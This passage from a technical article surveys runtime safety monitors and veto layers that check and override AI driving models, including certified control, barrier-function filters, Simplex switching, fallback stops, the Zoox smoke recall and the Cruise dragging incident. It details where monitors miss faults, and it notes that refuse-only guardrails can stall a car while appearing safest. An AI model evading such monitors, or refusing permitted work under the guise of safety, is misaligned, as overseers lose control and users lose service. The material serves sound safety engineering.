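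Engineers can calculate in advance what such a detector will find and what it will miss. With the roof lidar settings from a dataset Waymo published, an obstacle 75 m away must be about 17 cm wide to be certain to reflect a beam. By the same formula, 7 cm is enough at 30 m. The detector misses objects with very gently sloping surfaces. It also needs a reflection from the road in front of the obstacle, which the roof lidar gets only from 6.7 m outwards. One processor core on a small embedded computer takes 40 ms to process a scan. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 m in that time, and the error bound has to include that distance.

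Bansal and colleagues introduced detection faults in a simulated car to show that the safety layer responds to them. Their guarantee assumes that sensor data are always up to date and that the air is clear enough for the sensor's beams to return.

Jackson and colleagues considered and rejected a monitor with its own simplified perception. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions, and they argue that a conventional design can't do all three. In snow, for example, a simple monitor that brakes when 10% of lidar points show something close would stop for snowflakes, but one that waits for 90% would miss a motorcycle. A filter that tells snow from obstacles would help, but its complexity would make the monitor hard to verify.

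That objection is strong in bad weather but much weaker in clear air, where the geometric detector's limits are known. For a car with an AI driver, a geometric detector on a separate lidar probably offers the most protection for the effort, because it guards against failures to detect objects, which recur in fatal crashes. The detector should run on a separate computer, mainly for reliable timing.

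### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute propose an alternative called certified control, in which the main controller, rather than the monitor, must find evidence to support each action and submit it with the action. The monitor only checks the evidence, which is far easier than finding it.

The controller provides its evidence as a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation such as the position of the lane lines. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot invent them. A signature shows where a reading came from but not when it was taken, so in a practical version the sensors should also sign the time stamp.

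*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a certificate for driving straight ahead. Each lidar reflection shows that nothing blocked the line between the sensor and the point where the beam bounced back. If enough of these lines fill the lane, nothing large can be standing in it. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the height and width of the lane, include every row of beams within it and leave no wide horizontal gaps. Their setting rules out obstacles 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, which excludes a car but not a motorcycle. At 30 m, the same angular spacing would rule out anything wider than about 28 cm.

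The test used a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale, with confetti standing in for snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the remaining sensor points were dense enough for the monitor to accept the certificate. When the controller was altered to also discard reflections from plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the missing points left gaps and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor therefore caught the perception error without having to identify the cables as branches.

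The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, while the controller has 2,231, most of them from standard libraries. Jackson and colleagues also formally verified the monitor, proving that its code meets its specification. Checking a certificate takes tens of milliseconds, so it may not fit within a 30-millisecond cycle without faster code.

Evidence about lane lines is weaker because paint is a convention, not a physical barrier. The monitor for these certificates tests whether the claimed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether the camera image shows markings where they should be. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected lines where queueing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18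 s on a laptop, six times as long as a control cycle.

Another version used lidar to confirm that lane lines lie on the road. Chow and colleagues designed it after a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a bright reflection along the barrier for a lane line. When they raised one line of tape on a platform, the monitor rejected it. But the controller determines where the ground is without supplying evidence, so the monitor would accept a mistake about the ground.

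The lidar certificate treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size, and it can miss a thin horizontal bar, such as a car park barrier, that falls between rows of beams. Range may be a bigger obstacle on real roads, though tests at one-tenth scale would not reveal it. A beam from a roof lidar 2.2 m up that passes 1 m above the road at 96 m would not reach the ground until about 176 m, beyond the 75 m and 100 m ranges of the lidars that Bansal and colleagues used. On an empty road, such a beam returns nothing and so provides no evidence.

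Chow and colleagues also assume that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design, and they contrast this with end-to-end models. A lidar-based scheme could still use such models. The monitor's check doesn't depend on which component selects the lidar points, so ordinary software could assemble the certificate alongside the model. A car with only cameras would lack the lidar points needed for the certificate.

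### A supervisor for planned paths

Online verification means checking each planned path during driving, before the car follows it. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor for this at the Technical University of Munich, described in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*. It runs on a separate real-time computer and treats the driving software as a black box. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, this separation can let a strictly developed supervisor meet safety requirements that a learned planner could not.

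The supervisor first applies a time limit:

$$t - t_{\text{recv}} \le T_{\max}$$

Here $t$ is the present time, $t_{\text{recv}}$ is when the last valid path arrived, and $T_{\max}$ is the longest permitted wait. If no valid path arrives within $T_{\max}$ of the last one, the supervisor reports a failure. This detects a crashed or stalled planner, but the time limit alone would not detect one that keeps sending paths on time but bases them on old images. Detecting that would require each path to carry the time stamp of its oldest sensor reading.

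When a path arrives, the supervisor checks its acceleration, its curvature and how quickly the car would have to turn. It also scores the path for comfort and for departures from a reference route and speed. On an embedded processor, a check took 1.1 ms on average and 1.2 ms at worst in a series of 800. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 ms, but its slowest check took 1.5 ms. The embedded processor is the better choice because even the slowest check must meet the deadline. Moller and colleagues also saw occasional delays in the messages between the computers, which could matter more than the time the checks take.

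This early prototype was tested on recorded paths with artificial gaps between them. It detected the gaps but took no action because it has no fallback yet. It also does not check for collisions, so it would accept a smooth path into a stopped obstacle. The planned collision check will use objects detected by the main driving software, so it will miss any object that the software misses.

Mathematical proof can support this kind of monitoring. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a controller, that a vehicle stays within a set region around its next waypoint and arrives within a permitted range of speeds. The researchers then collect data from the real Autoware controller as it drives a simulated vehicle. This monitoring is meant to connect the proof, which covers only the model, to the software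 that actually runs. Both the proof and the monitoring concern how well the car follows waypoints, not whether the road to them is clear.

### Monitoring the actuator signals

A sound path can still result in a bad command at the wheels. *AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from researchers in Tallinn, describes a monitor for the last link before the actuators. Fixed rules flag steering that changes too fast, brake and throttle applied together, and messages that arrive at irregular intervals. Time stamps and sequence numbers would expose old or duplicate commands. A small neural network also learns what normal sequences of commands look like.

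The researchers tested only the neural network, on 400 simulated overtaking manoeuvres. It had to infer from steering and throttle signals when the car's estimate of its own position was wrong. It flagged 98.63% of the moments when the estimate was off by more than 1.5 m, and caught all seven main episodes in the test set. For errors between 1 m and 1.5 m, which should have triggered a warning, it flagged only 2 of 14 moments, so it gives little advance notice of serious faults.

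The network makes 20 judgements a second, so its false-alarm rate of 0.032% amounts to about 13 false alarms in 34 minutes of normal driving. That is too many if each one makes the car brake. A developer could require several alarms in a row, but this would slow the response. The rules for stale and duplicate commands may be more useful than the network because they need no training data, but they still need tests with delayed and repeated messages on real vehicle networks.

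### When the sensors cannot see

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), nobody had put out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote staff member. Zoox identified no injuries and no similar events, and recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

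A week before the recall became public, the head of US vehicle safety warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles obstructing emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

The recall report doesn't state the cause, so it is unclear whether the sensors failed to detect the smoke or the software failed to act on it. Smoke can make a veto layer's lidar fail in two opposite ways. Some beams bounce off the smoke and look like a nearby obstacle. Others never come back, and a layer that interprets "no reflection" as "no obstacle" will treat the road as clear. The layer should instead treat missing reflections as a lack of evidence that the road is clear. Certified control does this by requiring the controller to collect enough reflections from beyond the stopping distance before it can produce a valid certificate.

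A layer can also turn reduced visibility into a speed limit. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the delay, brakes, margin and 1.5 m allowance of the running example, the car can stop within the distance it can see only up to these speeds:

| Distance the sensors can see | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 75 m | 99 km/h |
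| 30 m | 58 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 7.5 m | 19 km/h |
| 3.5 m or less | 0 km/h |

The limit has to apply before the car reaches the smoke. Slowing from 50 km/h to 19 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes about 32 m, including the distance travelled during the 0.3 s delay. If the car detects the smoke only when its sensor readings disappear, it has to brake hard inside the smoke, where a following driver may not see it.

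Limiting speed is not enough at a fire, because a car moving at 19 km/h can avoid a wall and still drive over a hose or block a fire engine. The layer should treat thick smoke across the road as a closed road and refuse any command that would take the car into it. Steam from a drain or exhaust on a cold morning shouldn't trigger the same response. If the sensors still have enough range through it, the speed limit is sufficient.

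Before the July 15 software update, Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. Such measures can work even when smoke blinds every sensor on the car, but only after someone has reported the fire and the company has passed on the location.

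## Blocking, modifying or replacing a command that fails the check

The car keeps moving after a refusal, covering 0.4 m per control cycle at 50 km/h. The fallback that replaces the refused command can also cause a crash.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on the guardrails that developers usually put around language models, which only block outputs they classify as unsafe. Blocking may be enough for a chatbot, but when a car is heading for an obstacle, a model's refusal to steer can cause a collision.

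One test used a simple simulation in which a car travels at a constant 10 m/s and a language model can only steer left, steer right or go straight. A guardrail that only blocked commands did not raise the share of trips that reached the goal. It had the lowest crash rate of the methods compared, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused a command, so crash rate alone would have made it look like the safest design.

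Their alternative trains a monitor and a fallback together, using this value:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal picture of the situation, $\pi$ is a way of steering, $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. $V$ is the smallest $\ell$ the car will reach if it steers as well as possible from now on. The guardrail takes over when a proposed command would reduce that distance to zero or less. When the guardrail did all the steering, 77.3% of trips reached the goal and 18.8% failed. It also overestimated its fallback, approving 44% of the commands from which the fallback could not recover.

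Pandya and colleagues also paired the blocking monitor with separately trained fallbacks, but success barely improved. The monitor checked only the next step, so it raised the alarm when there was no longer room to steer clear. The timing of a refusal has to depend on what the fallback can still do. The stopping-distance limit does this for braking by refusing a command while the brakes can still stop the car.

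Engineers have five main designs to choose from. In the running example, with 28.5 m of usable clearance, they give quite different results:

| Design | What the car does instead of accelerating to 60 km/h | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last safe command | Holds 50 km/h | The old command stays safe until a new one arrives |
| Clamp to the nearest permitted value | Accelerates towards 58 km/h | A car within the limit now can stay within it |
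| Control barrier function | Brakes at 2.9 m/s² or accelerates at 1.9 m/s², depending on one setting | The formulas for the car and its brakes are right |
| Switch to a trusted controller | Brakes or steers as the controller dictates | The controller takes over while it can still avoid a crash |
| Choose among candidate plans | Follows another planner's path, or makes an emergency stop | At least one option is safe and the check can identify it |

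### Keeping the last safe command

The simplest layer blocks the new command and repeats the last one that passed. In the running example, that command is "hold 50 km/h", which passes with 6.3 m to spare. After 0.45 s it fails the check too, and a layer that only blocks has no safe command left to repeat.

Repeating a steering value is riskier. Suppose the car is following a bend with a 64 m radius when the layer starts repeating the steering angle just as the road straightens. One second later, the car is 1.5 m to the side of where it should be, probably across a lane line.

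A better version stores a whole plan that ends in a stop. The layer approves a new plan only if it contains a braking section that the car can complete safely. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the car follows the old one to a stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar scheme, in which a drone in unknown surroundings follows a path only if a certified backup manoeuvre remains available from it. The stored plan is safe as long as nothing new enters its path, so the layer must keep checking it against fresh readings.

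### Clamping to the nearest permitted value

A clamp replaces the refused value with the closest one inside the limit. To find the highest permitted speed in the running example, the layer sets the distance needed equal to the distance available:

$$0.3v + \frac{v^2}{12} + 2 = 28.5$$

The solution is 16.1 m/s, or 58 km/h. The clamp therefore cuts the request from 60 to 58 km/h and lets a car travelling at 50 km/h speed up towards a stopped obstacle.

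The arithmetic correctly shows that a car already travelling at 58 km/h at this spot could stop in time, but it omits the distance the car covers while accelerating, which leaves less room to brake. As the car approaches, the permitted speed drops by about 0.5 km/h per cycle. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² meets the falling limit after a third of a second, at 52 km/h, and must then brake at the full 6 m/s². If the car had braked at once, 4.3 m/s² would have been enough.

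Clamping works for limits that don't tighten as the car moves, such as a cap on throttle or sideways acceleration. The limit set by the distance to an obstacle does tighten as the car approaches, so clamping speed is safe there only if a second check looks ahead. Clamping also treats each value separately, although steering and braking often belong to one manoeuvre, so the fixed caps in *Causal Scene Narration* may have cut swerves short.

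### Filtering with a control barrier function

A control barrier function builds the look-ahead into the limit. It is a number $B$ that is positive while the car is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety. The filter lets $B$ fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. For a layer that works in cycles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rule as

$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(x_k)$$

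where $x_k$ is the car's state in cycle $k$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining safety that one cycle may use up. Among all the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the model's.

In the running example, the natural choice for $B$ is the spare clearance, meaning the distance $D$ to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

$$B = D - \left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + m\right)$$

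At 50 km/h this is 6.3 m. The distance $D$ shrinks at the car's speed $v$, and an acceleration $a$ changes the stopping distance, so

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -v - a\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right)$$

In continuous time the rule becomes $dB/dt \ge -\alpha B$, where the gain $\alpha$ sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. Solving for $a$ gives the highest permitted acceleration:

$$a \le \frac{\alpha B - v}{t + v/b}$$

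With a gain of 1 per second, the numerator is 6.3 − 13.9 and the denominator is 2.6, so the limit is −2.9 m/s² and the car has to brake. With a gain of 3 per second, the limit is +1.9 m/s², so a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² would go through almost unchanged.

Both settings are safe on paper. They differ in when the car starts to slow down and how hard it brakes later. The last column assumes that the model holds 50 km/h until the filter intervenes, and that the brakes respond at once:

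| Gain | Permitted acceleration with 28.5 m clear | Clearance at which the filter starts to slow the car | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | −2.9 m/s² | 36.1 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 3 per second | +1.9 m/s² | 26.9 m | 4.8 m/s² |

A low gain suits an obstacle that will certainly stay where it is, but in town it would make the car slow down for every parked van near its path. Here, the filter brakes with 28.5 m clear only if the gain is below about 2.2. A designer who prefers a higher gain should test it with the brakes' real delay, because the formula lets the acceleration change instantly.

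The safety guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. On a wet road, a filter still set for dry-road braking would calculate 6.3 m of spare clearance when there is none.

The filter can also run out of permitted commands. If a parked van pulled out and stopped 15 m ahead, $B$ would be −7.2 m and a gain of 1 would require braking at 8.1 m/s², which is more than the example car's brakes can deliver, so software searching for the best permitted command would find none. The designer has to decide beforehand what the car does in that case. Returning an error instead of a command would be a very bad response, because full braking would not prevent the collision but would cut the speed at impact from 50 to about 29 km/h. *Contingency Planning* describes a remedy called a backup barrier function, which counts a state as safe only if a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking, would keep the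 car safe from there. Under the stated assumptions, a permitted command then always exists, but the filter rules out some states from which a better manoeuvre would have worked. This remedy would not help with the van, because the car would already be too close to stop when the van pulled out.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The design that switches to a trusted controller is called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha described it in the 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity". Among its many later adaptations, Neural Simplex (2020) lets the trusted controller pass limited information to the complex one, so that fewer takeovers are needed, and Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection instead of control.

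The model drives while the safety value is at least $\delta$, and the trusted controller drives otherwise. If the safety value is spare clearance, $\delta$ must cover the most clearance the car can lose between two checks. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h loses 0.57 m per cycle, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.57 m, and larger if the layer might miss a cycle. With $\delta$ at 1 m, the trusted controller would take over 0.28 s after the model in the running example began to accelerate.

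A controller that only brakes is easy to verify, but it may leave the car standing in traffic. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) switches to a rule-based driver that can also steer round a static obstacle. In simulation with UniAD, one of three end-to-end models tested, the share of successful routes rose from 14% to 40%, and collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. Those figures are still terrible for a car, and the rule-based driver would need different settings on a real road. Its speed formula assumes braking of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage. In the running example, it would aim for a gap of 14 m to the stopped obstacle, but the car needs 20 m to stop even without the safety margin.

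The trusted controller may itself be complex. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes switching to a planner that weighs traffic rules and nearby hazards, and reports 89% fewer collisions in simulated encounters with vehicles running a red light. The simulator supplied the other vehicles' true speeds and lanes, which a real vehicle would have to estimate from its sensors. The planner would also be much harder to verify than a brake command.

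Perception Simplex, by contrast, always stops the car. Its geometric detector cannot locate lanes, so the system brakes even for objects that the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the driving model's lane lines to sort obstacles. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and does not respond to anything further away. In tests where the driving model was made to miss an obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed one run in ten and Synergistic Simplex seven in ten, both without collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a safety layer and always stopped with either one.

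Safety standards normally forbid this kind of borrowing. Bansal and colleagues justify it with a proof that the layer still catches every missed obstacle as long as the lane lines are right. The proof also requires stationary obstacles and working sensors. If the lane lines are wrong as well, the protection weakens. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error upsets the planner directly, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of a dangerous plan is $f_1$ in the older design and

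$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$$

in the new one. They call the added risk marginal, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance rises from 20% to 56%.

How often the two errors coincide is therefore critical, and the test used a single network to detect both lanes and obstacles. Its lane output does not depend on its obstacle output, as the proof requires, but both rely on the same cameras, lidar and trained weights. In the running example, if the network drew a lane line slightly too far to one side, it could place the stopped obstacle in the next lane, and the car would ease off the throttle and hit it.

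### Choosing among several candidate plans

A vehicle that runs two planners at once can reject one plan without interrupting the trip. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs a learned planner and a rule-based one side by side. A shared check rejects any plan predicted to cause a collision within 2 s, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction. Mosaic scores the remaining plans for progress, comfort and distance from danger, and the car follows the best one. If both plans fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

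In 1,118 simulated scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, a learned planner and a rule-based planner each caused 25 collisions with their original safety checks. Mosaic, which combines the two planners under a shared check, caused 16 collisions, but it caused 40 when that check was removed. With the shared check, the learned planner alone caused 15 collisions and the rule-based planner alone caused 17, so almost all the gain in safety came from the check and its harder braking. The original checks worked only below 18 km/h and braked half as hard. Le Large and colleagues judge that no planner could have avoided ten of Mosaic's 16 collisions, because of faults in the recorded data.

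Adding the second planner improved progress. Seventeen scenarios scored zero, compared with 23 and 28 for the single planners with the shared check. On a harder benchmark, each planner on its own scored zero in scenes with crashed cars ahead, while Mosaic scored 29.8 out of 100 by switching between them while driving.

A spare plan helps less than the planners' separate failure rates suggest, because planners tend to fail together. The rule-based planner failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and the learned one in 0.37%. If those failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.002% of steps. Both failed in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. Of the steps where at least one plan failed, about one in six had no usable plan.

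In the running example, a plan to accelerate at 2 m/s² to 60 km/h covers 31 m in 2 s, so the check rejects it. A plan to hold 50 km/h covers 27.8 m, so it passes, and will keep passing for about another 0.05 s. The emergency stop has room to spare at this speed. But with the example's 0.3 s delay, a car travelling faster than about 98 km/h needs more road to stop than it would cover in 2 s at that speed, even braking at 8 m/s². The check should therefore look far enough ahead to cover the whole emergency stop.

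The best way to enforce the stopping-distance limit is probably to use a barrier function for small corrections and back it up with a braking controller that depends on neither the model nor the filter's search for a command. *Contingency Planning* reports that advanced systems often combine the two this way. Several planners can also help keep the car moving, but they should come before the braking controller and never replace it.

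### Telling the model why its command failed

Refusing unsafe plans makes a car safer and can also leave it stuck. *AutoAgent0* measured both effects by adding parts one at a time around the same driving model, in simulated routes with unusual hazards:

| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Refuse unsafe plans and brake | 60.0% | 0.095 |
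| Also correct the list of detected objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Also plan a recovery manoeuvre | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Refusing commands alone cut collisions by almost four fifths but slightly lowered the success rate. With recovery manoeuvres, the car completed more routes, but collisions almost tripled from their lowest level because driving round a blockage is riskier than staying stopped.

If the layer sends the planner the limit that the command broke, the planner can search for a better option than stopping. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer translates the broken limit into a form the planner accepts and requests one new plan. If the new plan passes, the car follows it. If not, the layer overrides the planner. In the running example, the message could contain the obstacle's position, the 28.5 m available and the 30.1 m that the command needs. A message containing only "refused" would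 not indicate whether the planner should slow down, change lane or try 59 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues report that a planner given such constraints completed 29 of 39 runs in which there was an undetected obstacle in its lane. They give no result for the same planner without the constraints, so the figure doesn't show how much the constraints helped. They had to use a different simulator and planner for this test because their end-to-end model has no input for constraints. Many end-to-end models lack this input, so a developer who wants feedback has to plan for it when choosing a model.

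*AutoAgent0* provides better evidence. When every plan fails its check, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre from a list of fifteen, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into paths and checks them. With up to three attempts allowed, 77.3% of routes succeeded when the model was not told why earlier attempts had failed, compared with 83.4% when it was. The version that gave reasons also barred the type of manoeuvre that had just failed, which may account for some of the gain. It had slightly more collisions, at 0.145 per route compared with 0.125.

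The feedback has to fit the time available. In the running example, the car can hold 50 km/h for 0.45 s before it must brake hard. A model that needs 101 ms per run could try again four times at most, and one that needs 717 ms could not finish once. The vision-language models in *AutoAgent0* typically took between 4 and 9 s per request, and the simulator was paused while they ran. At 50 km/h, a real car would travel at least 60 m in that time. This kind of recovery planning is therefore for a car that has already stopped. A moving car should start braking as soon as the layer refuses the command, and ease off if a better plan arrives.

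*Contingency Planning* warns that a filter that corrects every mistake during training can hide errors from the driving policy, which then never learns to avoid them. Developers can prevent this by penalizing the policy in training each time the filter refuses a command, even when the correction worked.

### Preventing rapid switching and endless retries

Using a single threshold for both takeover and handback can make control flip back and forth. Suppose the trusted controller takes over when the spare clearance falls below 1 m and hands back control as soon as the clearance exceeds 1 m. Braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h regains 0.05 m per cycle, while one cycle of the model's acceleration loses 0.57 m. The car would brake for about eleven cycles, accelerate for one, and start again. The logs would show takeovers a fraction of a second apart, and the passengers would feel a shudder.

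The usual solution is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. ARGUS takes over when four of its last five checks find a hazard and returns control only after 20 clear checks in a row, equal to 1 s of simulated driving. Wang and colleagues tried other settings with UniAD. When ARGUS took over after a single alarm, the proportion of unnecessary takeovers rose from a third to 70%. When it waited for eight alarms in ten checks, it missed half of the necessary takeovers. They also tested shorter and longer waits before returning control. Waiting for 20 clear checks gave the best result, but this test covered only ten routes, so the exact number means little.

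Waiting for several alarms before enforcing the stopping-distance limit is dangerous. With real camera processing, each ARGUS check took 365 ms, so four would take almost 1.5 s, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 20 m. *AutoAgent0* describes a simulated crash in which a rival monitor needed three consecutive warnings to intervene. The warning ended too soon to trigger it, and the car hit a pedestrian. The layer should refuse a command at the first failed distance check and wait only before handing control back. Requiring repeated alarms is reasonable for slower problems, such as a car that is no longer making progress.

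Switching between planners has a smaller drawback. In four of Mosaic's 14 scenario types, the combination scored up to 2.4 points below the better of its two planners because it sometimes switched briefly to the weaker one.

Retries need a limit on number and time, and some reason to expect a different result. *AutoAgent0* caps requests at three per recovery episode, but a new episode can begin when the last one ends. In one run, a small vision-language model tried creeping forward, swerving left and creeping again, but changing the manoeuvre did not help because the model misjudged each time how the vehicle in its way was moving. The car collided and ran out of time with 73% of the route complete. A designer should therefore also cap the number of episodes at one location. Once the car reaches that cap, it should stay in a safe position and ask a remote operator for help.

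The safety response also shouldn't have to outscore the model's plan to take effect. In the same tests, a rule-based monitor correctly issued a braking request as animals crossed the road, but the system was set to follow the higher-scoring plan, which was the model's. Scoring inside a check can have a similar effect. The check in *AutoAgent0* adds up several measures, so a plan that comes too close in time to another vehicle can still pass if it makes good progress and keeps to its lane. A plan that breaks a distance limit should be rejected regardless of how it scores on other measures.

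### The fallback needs checking too

Every design in this section ends in a last resort, usually braking, and often nothing checks it. Mosaic's emergency stop bypasses the check that every other plan must pass, and so does the final braking in *AutoAgent0*. This exemption makes sense because a check that could refuse the last resort might leave the car with no command at all.

But an unchecked stop can be dangerous. Mosaic's car brakes in a straight line, so from 50 km/h on a bend with a 64 m radius, it would end up about 1.1 m outside the curve, enough to cross a lane line. Harder braking also puts the driver behind at risk, because the safe gap under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule is larger when the car in front brakes harder.

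In each cycle, the veto layer can confirm that a safe stop is available before it approves the model's command. When a command fails, the layer then already has a stop that passed the check moments earlier. If no stop passes, the layer should choose the least harmful one and record that it did so.

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a car to a minimal risk condition. The simplest is stopping in the lane, which needs only working brakes and a clear path ahead but leaves the car where others may run into it. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to keep driving after something has gone wrong, perhaps with damaged sensors. The choice between them depends on a diagnosis of the fault, which may be mistaken.

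In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had classified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to clear the lane. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. Exponent traced the error to an incorrect record of the pedestrian's position just before impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected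 them but did not identify or track them.

The pullover could have continued for up to 30 m. It ended early because one rear wheel was turning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the others. The car misdiagnosed this as a faulty wheel sensor and shut down. A simple comparison of wheel speeds therefore stopped the car after its far more capable perception system had failed.

A veto layer could have tested the pullover command before the car carried it out. A check against the car's list of detected objects would have found the way clear, because the pedestrian was missing from the list. The layer would have had to require positive evidence that nobody was under or against the car before allowing it to move. Few cars have sensors that can provide this evidence, so the practical rule is to stay still after any contact with a possible person until a human has looked. In November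 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one. A car should move before a human has looked only if there is a specific reason, such as being stopped on a railway crossing.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day, but they played a video of the crash without mentioning the pullover. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

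## Veto layers in vehicles now on the road

Companies reveal much less about the veto layers in their cars than researchers do about prototypes. Waymo and NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also supplies driving software to car companies, describe theirs only in general terms. The rules for two open-source systems, openpilot and Autoware, are public, so anyone can work out how either system would handle a particular command.

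### Waymo's validation layer

A generative model plans the paths that Waymo's cars follow. Waymo says in its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) that a separate "onboard validation layer" verifies those paths. According to the post, this check is possible because the model outputs readable descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, in addition to the learned codes that its parts exchange and people cannot read. Ordinary software can compare a planned path with these descriptions.

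Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the company's veto layer, which checks every path the AI model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The Waymo Critic is a separate system that reviews driving in logs and simulations and cannot stop a command.

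Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This differs clearly from the Simplex architecture, where the trusted part is simple enough to verify. Perhaps fixed code tests the physical limits and a learned component interprets the traffic laws. Waymo doesn't explain in the post how two such parts would work together, or whether the learned one could overrule the fixed one.

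Neither post specifies whether the layer has its own computer, sensors or object detector, so it is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December post, the model that plans the path also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals to locate obstacles, it will miss any obstacle the model misses.

Both posts also omit the thresholds, the fallback and the refusal rate. In the running example, Waymo's description implies that the layer would block the command to accelerate to 60 km/h. It does not specify whether the car would then hold its speed, brake or follow a different path.

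Waymo reports that its vehicles have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, and in these posts Waymo does not compare results with and without the veto layer. The layer also failed to stop vehicles from driving into closed freeway lanes, which led to the November 2026 recall.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA announced Halos, its collection of safety hardware, software and testing services, in March 2025. A diagram in a product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows the part that resembles a veto layer. In the diagram, an end-to-end model sits beside a "modular stack" with separate perception, prediction and planning, along with boxes for "safety guardrails" and "anomalies and uncertainty". The car's controls receive either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan".

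This is a switch between whole plans, similar to the Simplex architecture, rather than a filter that slightly adjusts the model's plan. The brief doesn't say what makes a plan fail, how quickly the switch happens or which component writes the fallback plan, though it is probably the modular stack. NVIDIA's later documents add little. Its safety report recommends combining generative driving models with guardrails and good estimates of their uncertainty. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states that Halos pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks" but doesn't describe them.

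The most concrete account comes from Ksenia Se of the technology newsletter Turing Post, who rode through San Francisco in a Mercedes-Benz in 2026 with Ali Kani of NVIDIA's automotive division. Kani gave the example of a junction with a "no right on red" rule. The end-to-end model might propose the turn when there is a gap in traffic, and the rule-based stack would block it. NVIDIA told her that this stack also detects signs and predicts the risk of a collision.

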